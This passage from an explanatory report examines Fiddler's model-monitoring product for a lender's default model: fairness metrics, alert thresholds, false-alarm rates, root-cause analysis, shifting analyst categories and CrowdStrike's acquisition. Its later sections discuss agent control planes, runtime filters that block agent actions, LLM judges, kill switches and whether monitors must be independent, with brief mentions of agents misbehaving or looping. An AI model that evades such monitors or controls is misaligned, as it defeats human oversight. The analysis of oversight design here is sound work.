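Suppose group 1's lower and upper halves have average predicted repayment probabilities of 0.65 and 0.95, and group 2's have 0.75 and 0.85. Both groups average 0.80, so QDD with a single bin is zero. With two bins, QDD is −0.10 for the lower half and +0.10 for the upper half, because group 1's weaker applicants score lower than group 2's and its stronger applicants score higher.

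FairCanary also estimates which features produce the gap. Many monitoring systems already calculate how much each feature contributed to each prediction. If those contributions add up to the difference between the prediction and a fixed reference value, the software can average them within each group and subtract one group's averages from the other's. Ghosh and colleagues argue from the number of calculations required that reusing the contributions makes FairCanary at least ten times faster than earlier methods.

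They tested it on simulated data, using a formula that predicted salaries for 20,000 invented job seekers a day. On the second of three days, a planted bug recorded every woman as having no postgraduate degree. The average gap between women and men went from $156 in the women's favour to $8,677 against them, and the explanation correctly attributed the change to education. The gap returned to normal on the third day. The change was more than twice what the published description implies. By that description, a fifth of the women would lose $20,000 each, lowering the women's average by about $4,000, so the simulated data evidently differed from the description.

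Ghosh and colleagues also applied the four-fifths rule to the same bug. The ratio was 0.99 when they counted a predicted salary above $50,000 as the favourable outcome, 0.85 at $100,000 and 0.66 at $200,000, so only the highest cut-off would have set off an alert. This is a good argument for comparing whole distributions, but their test of QDD used only one bin, so it compared averages and did not test QDD's use of quantiles.

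FairCanary's users still have to choose the number of bins and the size of gap that triggers an alert. Ghosh and colleagues say that without true outcomes the gaps are best-case approximations of real discrimination, and they recommend using QDD alongside measures that need labels. They also offer a correction that gives each member of the disadvantaged group the score of the equally ranked person in the other group. They consider it justified only if bias is the sole rational explanation for the gap. A US lender that did this would be setting scores by group membership, which could itself be unlawful discrimination.

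### What the current product offers

Fiddler later removed its ready-made fairness feature in version 24.8, released in June 2024 (Cartacio and Sharma, 2024, *Release Notes*). Fiddler's *Python Client History* lists the removal of the corresponding function from the code library and refers customers to charts and custom metrics. The 35 built-in metrics that Fiddler now lists for machine-learning models include neither QDD nor any other fairness metric.

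The bank can still write its own formula for the approval rate, apply it to each group and set an alert on the result, but that takes more work and leaves more room for error than a built-in measure. A rival product from Databricks does some of this automatically. The company's *Monitor fairness and bias for classification models* describes four comparisons between groups that the software calculates.

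None of these methods works unless the bank knows who belongs to which group. The model doesn't need that information, and the bank can upload it as metadata for monitoring only. But US lenders generally may not ask for an applicant's race except on mortgage applications. A lender can guess race from surnames and addresses, but wrong guesses make gaps look smaller. If the true approval rates of two equally large groups are 60% and 42%, and the lender puts 20% of each in the wrong group, it will measure 56.4% and 45.6%. The measured ratio is then 0.81 instead of the true 0.70, so the model passes the four-fifths test.

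### Setting an alert

Fiddler lets customers set alerts on traffic, column statistics, drift, data integrity, performance and custom metrics. A rule can cover a whole model or one segment, such as applications from the partner website. The alert limit can be an absolute value or a change from an earlier period, such as traffic 10% lower than at the same time a week ago. Like a rolling baseline, a relative limit stops catching a fault that lasts longer than the comparison period, because the earlier data then contains the fault too.

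Every rule needs a "critical" threshold and may have a lower "warning" one. In a sample rule from Fiddler, the software issues a warning when more than 5% of a day's records lack an age, and a critical alert when more than 10% do. The time window also matters. If the bank receives 200 applications a day, or about eight an hour, one missing age is 0.5% of a day's applications but about 12% of an hour's, so the same rule with an hourly window would raise a critical alert.

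Customers can also make a rule wait before it evaluates a window, which helps when data arrive late. If new records later change the result, Fiddler revises the alert and sends another notice. It sends notices by email, through PagerDuty (a service that contacts whoever is on call) or to chat tools such as Slack and Microsoft Teams. Engineers who already use Datadog to watch their servers can see Fiddler's accuracy, traffic and drift figures there, according to Datadog's *Fiddler*.

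An alert can also fail after the software detects the problem. Fiddler's *Product Releases* reports that a form in its new interface saved the wrong identifier for PagerDuty services from release 26.17 until release 26.30 in late 2026. Rules that customers set up there never paged anyone, although the form still showed the service as selected. Customers can send a test notice for any rule, and should do so to confirm that it reaches the right person.

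### False alarms

Monitoring 25 features for drift and for three kinds of invalid value takes 100 checks a day. If each check has a 1% chance of a false alarm and the checks are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm on a given day is

1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ = 63%.

The bank would get about 100 false alarms in 100 days. If one real fault occurred, staff would have to recognise it among them. In practice, checks are seldom independent, because features such as income and loan size tend to move together. This correlation concentrates the false alarms on fewer days, but the average is still one a day.

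Each check would need a false-alarm rate of about 0.05% to bring the daily chance of a false alarm down to 5%, and such strict limits would miss more real faults. The bank could instead act only when the same check fails two days in a row. If the days were independent, this would cut the daily chance of a false alarm to about 1%, but the bank would respond to real faults a day later. It could also page someone only for the few features that matter most and put the rest in a weekly summary.

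Research on practitioners supports keeping the number of alerts small. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production* (2026), a literature review, lists alert quality and setting thresholds among the difficulties teams report. It concludes that setup choices affect whether alerts are useful or add to alert fatigue, the habit of ignoring alarms after too many false ones. False alarms also take up skilled people's time. *We Have No Idea How Models will Behave in Production until Production* (2024), an interview study, found that maintaining deployed models was manual, repetitive and done in teams, although the researchers had expected that engineers could largely automate it.

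Fiddler can test a proposed alert threshold on past data and count how often it would have triggered, but the company announced this feature only for generative AI applications. For a loan model, the bank would have to run that test itself.

### From an alert to its cause

Suppose the bank gets a critical drift alert for income on a Tuesday. The analyst on call opens the chart and clicks on Tuesday's point, which brings up a root-cause panel with four tabs: recent records, drift, data integrity and further charts. On the drift tab, Fiddler ranks each feature by its drift multiplied by its "feature impact", or influence on the model's predictions. The figures might be as follows.

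| Feature | Drift (JSD) | Feature impact | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.120 |
| Loan purpose | 0.45 | 0.05 | 0.023 |
| Existing debts | 0.04 | 0.35 | 0.014 |

Loan purpose has drifted most, but the model hardly uses it, so the analyst starts with income. Fiddler began by selling explanations, but its current product shows only dashes in the last two columns until the customer uploads its own impact values.

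The analyst then compares Tuesday's incomes with the baseline and finds a new cluster at about a twelfth of the usual level. The integrity tab shows no violations, because $5,000 is a valid income. Splitting the records by source shows that all the low incomes come from the partner website, which suggests a switch from annual to monthly figures.

Feature impact describes the model and does not prove the cause of a problem. It can show that a change in income would move the scores a lot, but not why incomes changed or whether the new scores are wrong. When two features carry similar information, the model may rely on either one, so a feature with low impact may still matter in the world. Ghosh and colleagues add that different explanation methods often give conflicting results.

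The analyst can test the suspicion by multiplying the incomes in the partner's applications by twelve and scoring the applications again. If the scores return to their usual range and the partner confirms the change, the bank has found the cause.

### Choosing a response

The right response depends on that cause.

| Finding | Response |
|---|---|
| The partner has started sending monthly incomes | Repair the feed and correct the stored records |
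| The trouble began when the bank installed a new model version | Roll back to the old version |
| A campaign brought richer applicants, and the model still predicts well in each income band | Leave the model alone and consider a new baseline |
| Defaults have risen by a similar proportion in every band | Scale up the predicted probabilities or move the cut-off |
| Some kinds of borrower have become riskier and others have not | Retrain on recent loans |

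When performance falls, Fiddler advises customers to look at drift first, judge whether the cause is temporary, and try a small change such as a new cut-off. It says retraining usually gives the best results but can be slow and expensive. Retraining takes even longer for a lender because the newest loans have no labels yet.

Rolling back is quick if the bank has kept the old model and everything it needs to run. Shankar, Garcia and colleagues interviewed 18 engineers for *Operationalizing Machine Learning* (2022) and identified versioning as one of three factors that govern success in production, along with velocity and validation. But a rollback wouldn't help with the monthly incomes, because the old model would read the same broken feed.

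Repairing the feed protects only future applicants. The bank also has to find everyone it scored on a monthly income, score them again with the correct figure, and reconsider the applications it wrongly refused.

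## Weighing the analyst recognition and what became of the category

Gartner and Forrester sell research to companies that buy technology, and many vendors of monitoring software put badges on their websites to advertise the reports that name them. Fiddler has advertised these five reports.

| Date of report | Report | Fiddler's category | What a place means |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 October 2019 | Gartner, Cool Vendors in Enterprise AI Governance and Ethical Response | AI governance | One of five emerging vendors to watch |
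| 29 July 2021 | Gartner, Hype Cycle for Analytics and Business Intelligence | Explainable AI | An example of a company that sells the technology |
| 2 August 2021 | Gartner, Hype Cycle for Data Science and Machine Learning | Explainable AI | An example of a company that sells the technology |
| 1 September 2021 | Gartner, Market Guide for AI Trust, Risk and Security Management | Explainability; data anomaly detection | An example of a company that offers those functions |
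| Second quarter of 2026 | Forrester, Agentic Control Plane Solutions Landscape | Agentic control plane | One of 33 companies in an overview of the market |

None of these listings ranks Fiddler against its competitors, and none has MPM as its category.

### How to read a listing

Fiddler Labs (2019), as the company was then called, announced its first award in December 2019, while it was still running trials of its product with banks and other firms. It expected general release early the next year, so Gartner's analysts could judge the idea and an early version but had little evidence of how the product performed in use.

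A Hype Cycle is a chart on which Gartner plots technologies from early excitement through disappointment to routine use. The position on the curve describes the technology, in this case explainable AI, and Gartner names "sample vendors" only as examples. Fiddler announced its two 2021 entries together.

The Market Guide comes closest to recognising MPM. In the passage Fiddler quoted, Gartner describes data anomaly detection as monitoring production data for drift, bias, attacks and data-entry mistakes, which is much of what MPM did. But Gartner used its own name for this work, and Fiddler added the term MPM when it announced the listing.

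The number of companies in the 2026 Landscape comes from Airia (2026), another vendor on the list. Forrester compares vendors in a separate type of report, the Wave. In *Launching The Agentic Development Platforms Vendor Landscape, Q3 2026*, about a neighbouring market, Forrester tells buyers to use a Landscape to learn what each vendor focuses on, and says a Wave comparing the top performers will follow.

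Vendors sometimes overstate what a listing means. After Gartner published a guide to AI evaluation tools in February 2026, Comet correctly reported that it was a "Representative Vendor". Sharma (2026), who runs HoneyHive, said in *HoneyHive Recognized in the 2026 Gartner® Market Guide* that Gartner had recognised the company as "an emerging leader" in the same guide. Market Guides don't give vendors such grades. The phrase matches a label from a different Gartner product, the Emerging Market Quadrant. Arize AI, one of Fiddler's main rivals, announced that it had been placed in that quadrant as an "Emerging Leader".

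In the standard disclaimer that Fiddler printed under its announcements, Gartner says that it endorses no vendor and that its research consists of opinions. Listings also go out of date as products change. When Fiddler announced its place in the 2021 guide, it advertised built-in fairness checks for combined groups, but it removed its ready-made fairness feature in 2024.

Fiddler has announced places on startup lists such as the Forbes AI 50, the CB Insights AI 100 and Andreessen Horowitz's top 50 data startups. Such lists are based on how promising a company looks, not on tests of whether its software catches faults.

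Customer reviews could help more, but there are few. Gartner Peer Insights' *AI Evaluation and Observability Platforms Reviews and Ratings* lists 12 products with three ratings in total, so the one perfect score is a single person's opinion. Fiddler is not among the 12. PeerSpot, another review site, publishes "mindshare" percentages that measure visits to its own pages, though they look like market shares.

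### Other names for the same work

MPM seems to have remained Fiddler's own term. Seldon, which sells software for running models, uses the initials for something narrower. Its *MPM Module* describes "Model Performance Metrics", a component that compares predictions with later feedback to calculate measures such as accuracy, so a lender could use it only once that feedback arrives.

Fiddler's rivals mostly settled on "observability", a term from conventional software for working out what a system is doing from the records it produces. Arize's entry on Gartner's review site still describes tracking metrics and drift in machine-learning models, while Arize's own announcement emphasises tracing and evaluating agents. Galileo calls its product an "agent observability and guardrails platform" in its marketing page *6 Best Arize Alternatives in 2026*. The large cloud companies sell monitoring as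 part of larger products, and Forrester evaluates Amazon, Google and Microsoft as "AI platforms", along with Databricks and DataRobot.

Gartner has also moved towards observability. Gartner (2026) forecast that by 2028 half of generative AI deployments would include investment in "LLM observability", which means monitoring large language models for problems such as made-up answers, bias and cost. It expected demand for explainable AI, the label Fiddler started with in 2018, to drive that growth, and it defined the term in almost the same words as in the 2021 Hype Cycle.

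These name changes matter to the bank because the products have changed too. Gartner's *Market Guide for AI Evaluation and Observability Platforms* (2026) covers nondeterministic AI applications, which can answer the same request differently. Gartner's mandatory features for the category include storing and testing prompts, running automatic evaluations and recording each step an application takes, but not checking for data drift or missing values. The bank's default model always gives the same application the same score. Its main risks are changing borrowers and broken data feeds, so a product with every feature on Gartner's list could still miss the switch to monthly incomes.

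It is unclear whether the February guide names Fiddler. The company publicised its earlier listings but doesn't appear to have announced one in this guide, which suggests that Gartner left it out. Gartner reserves the full text for clients, but a buyer can check the copy that Splunk, a monitoring company, offers for download on its page *Gartner ® Market Guide for AI Evaluation and Observability Platforms*. The page highlights Gartner's forecast that 60% of software engineering teams will use such platforms by 2028, up from 18% in 2025. This forecast covers adoption and doesn't measure how well the platforms work.

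### How Fiddler changed its own label

In February 2023, Fiddler (2023) still called itself a pioneer in MPM and said that "observability solutions" lacked the deeper explanations and analysis its product offered. The distinction was already weak, since its 2021 announcements had said that MPM gave customers "observability into their machine learning models". The company later adopted the term, and its *Product Overview* refers to "Fiddler AI Observability (formerly Model Performance Management)".

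The next change came on 27 January 2026 with a $30 million Series C round led by RPS Ventures. In the press release, Fiddler (2026) said it wanted to become the "neutral control plane" for AI systems made of several parts. In computer networks, the control plane determines where traffic may go, while other equipment carries it.

In the blog post announcing the round, which brought its total funding to $100 million, Fiddler also retells its history. It says it began with explanations, then built tools to track drift and so "defined a new AI category of AI Observability", and then saw that customers needed control. Fiddler doesn't mention MPM in this account, although it had relaunched the company under that name. It also claims to have defined a category that it was distancing itself from in 2023.

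Most of the monitoring functions outlasted the Model Performance Management name. Fiddler's current documentation still covers drift, data integrity, accuracy, alerts and custom metrics for ordinary models. The main loss is the ready-made fairness feature.

### What agents added

An agent is a program in which a language model repeatedly chooses the next step, often by calling other software. The bank might use one to answer each customer's loan enquiry by looking up current interest rates, requesting a credit report, running the default model and drafting a reply. Fiddler argued that watching such a system isn't enough, and listed four kinds of control.

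The first, causal control, depends on a trace, which records every step and what led to it. If a reply quotes the wrong interest rate, an engineer can see whether the agent used an old rate sheet or the language model generated a number with no source. Tracing an error this way is close to MPM's root-cause analysis, but applied to a sequence of actions instead of a table of features.

Policy control is a larger change, because the software acts before any harm is done. MPM would alert an analyst to a bad result, but a runtime rule can stop the agent from sending a customer's credit file to the wrong address. Mistakes by the monitor then become more expensive. Suppose a rule wrongly blocks 1% of harmless steps, and an enquiry takes 20 steps. If the errors are independent, the share of harmless enquiries that it interrupts is

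1 − 0.99²⁰ = 18%.

A false block stops a customer's enquiry, whereas a false drift alert only wastes an analyst's time. The checks also take time. *CrowdStrike to acquire cybersecurity startups Fiddler AI, Dreadnode for reported $495M* (Deutscher, 2026) reports Fiddler's claim that its filtering models, called Centor, add less than 80 milliseconds to each request they review. Twenty reviews in a row could therefore add a delay of up to 1.6 seconds, which is acceptable for a loan enquiry but might not be for a phone conversation.

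What Fiddler calls measurement control requires grading the agent's answers. Companies often use another language model as the judge, and Fiddler acknowledges that such judges can be biased, inconsistent and sensitive to the wording of their instructions. The lender's labels have the opposite problem, since they are reliable but arrive late. The bank can grade an agent's reply within seconds, but the grade may be wrong, so people need to check a sample.

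The last kind is cost control. If each call costs $0.02, an enquiry that needs 10 calls costs $0.20, but an agent stuck in a loop of 500 failed attempts costs $10. A daily spending alert would arrive after the money was spent.

Fiddler's general case for control is less convincing than these examples. The company repeats the claim that 95% of generative AI pilots fail, linking to a Forbes article without explaining what counted as failure. It also argues that the EU's AI Act and the risk framework of the US standards agency NIST point towards a control plane. Fiddler describes both as calling for continuing oversight, and the AI Act as also requiring records. A bank could provide that oversight and those records with separate tools.

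### The sale to CrowdStrike

On 3 November 2026, CrowdStrike announced an agreement to buy Fiddler. It did not disclose the price, but the *Wall Street Journal* put it at about $400 million, four times what Fiddler had raised from investors. Otto (2026), in *CrowdStrike moves to acquire Fiddler and Dreadnode*, reports that CrowdStrike expects to pay mostly in cash and to hand over some of its own shares in stages as conditions are met.

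Fiddler's technology will become the basis of a product called Falcon Observe. *CrowdStrike's 5 Biggest Moves At Fal.Con 2026 Europe* (Alspach, 2026) reports that CrowdStrike expects the Fiddler deal to close in the quarter ending 31 January 2027. *Crwd rallies on $43.9 billion Zscaler deal, Q3 beats* (Walsh, 2026) covers CrowdStrike's results of 23 November and its far larger agreement to buy the network security company Zscaler, but doesn't mention Fiddler. Customers should treat the Fiddler sale as pending until CrowdStrike confirms that it has closed.

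Fiddler had tried to move beyond the word "observability", writing in January that "visibility is not the same thing as control". CrowdStrike (2026) returned to the word in its headline, which said it was buying "agent observability", and its chief executive, George Kurtz, compared the product to a flight recorder. CrowdStrike put the power to stop agents in its own Falcon Guardian product, which gained an "AI Kill Switch" the same week.

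What happens to monitoring for ordinary models matters more to the bank. Otto says CrowdStrike is acquiring functions that test agents before release, trace their decisions, flag changed behaviour and made-up answers, and keep records for audits. He doesn't mention models like the bank's, and neither do Alspach and Deutscher. CrowdStrike may still support them, but before renewing, a customer should get a written commitment. The customer should also export its historical measures, because a model that predicts defaults needs more than a year of them.

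### Does a monitor have to be neutral?

When it announced the Forrester listing, Fiddler argued that the companies that build and run agents must not own the layer that governs those agents, because "a vendor can't impartially govern its own agents, let alone a competitor's". Within months it agreed to join CrowdStrike, which builds its own AI systems. CrowdStrike's SafeMind includes an offensive model, Red Tempest, that attacks customers' systems to find weaknesses.

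This matters less if the bank builds its loan agent with Amazon's or Google's tools, because CrowdStrike has no more reason than Fiddler had to favour either company. CrowdStrike has a conflict of interest when the agent is its own. It also has one when its Falcon Guardian product fails to stop a harmful action, because CrowdStrike would then own the record of what went wrong.

Fiddler's argument also went further than Forrester's. Forrester's *Announcing Our Evaluation Of The Agent Control Plane Market* says that oversight must sit outside the systems that build and run agents, so that it keeps working when an agent misbehaves. Its examples include Airbnb, where separate guardrails halt product experiments that go wrong, and JPMorgan, where a risk team checks models independently of the teams that build them. In both cases one company owns the monitor and the thing it monitors, so the examples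 support separate systems and staff but don't show that the owners must be different.

Fiddler's design only partly fits Forrester's principle. Forrester wants oversight outside the agent's "execution loop", while Fiddler describes its control plane as "sitting in the execution path", where it can block an action. A filter can run on separate machines and still be in that path. Before deploying the agent, the bank should decide whether to stop it or let it continue unchecked if the filter fails.

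Gade publicly explained the sale by saying that AI security and observability are converging, and that companies need to understand their agents, intervene when they go wrong and explain why. This is a reason to combine the two products, but it does not address his own company's earlier objection about neutrality.

### Results from customers

Fiddler names many customers in its announcements but reports few results. In January 2026 it said that some of the world's largest institutions, including the US Navy, used its explanations at scale. In its 2023 release it promised savings of "time, effort, and money". Neither these announcements nor the 2021 launch post compares a customer's results before and after adopting the product, so buyers can't tell from them how much the software helped.

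A useful result would be, for example, that a lender used to take 20 days to notice a broken data feed, now takes two, and gets three false alarms a month. Readers would also need to know what else had changed, since a company that buys monitoring software often hires people to run it at the same time.

The bank can produce such a figure during a trial. It could replay two years of old applications, including the month in which the partner website began sending monthly incomes, and count how many days each product took to raise an alert and how many false alarms it raised. It should also run a simple script on the same records that calculates PSI each week and counts missing values. If the script finds the same faults just as quickly, the bank would be paying mainly for the charts, the alert routing and the stored records.
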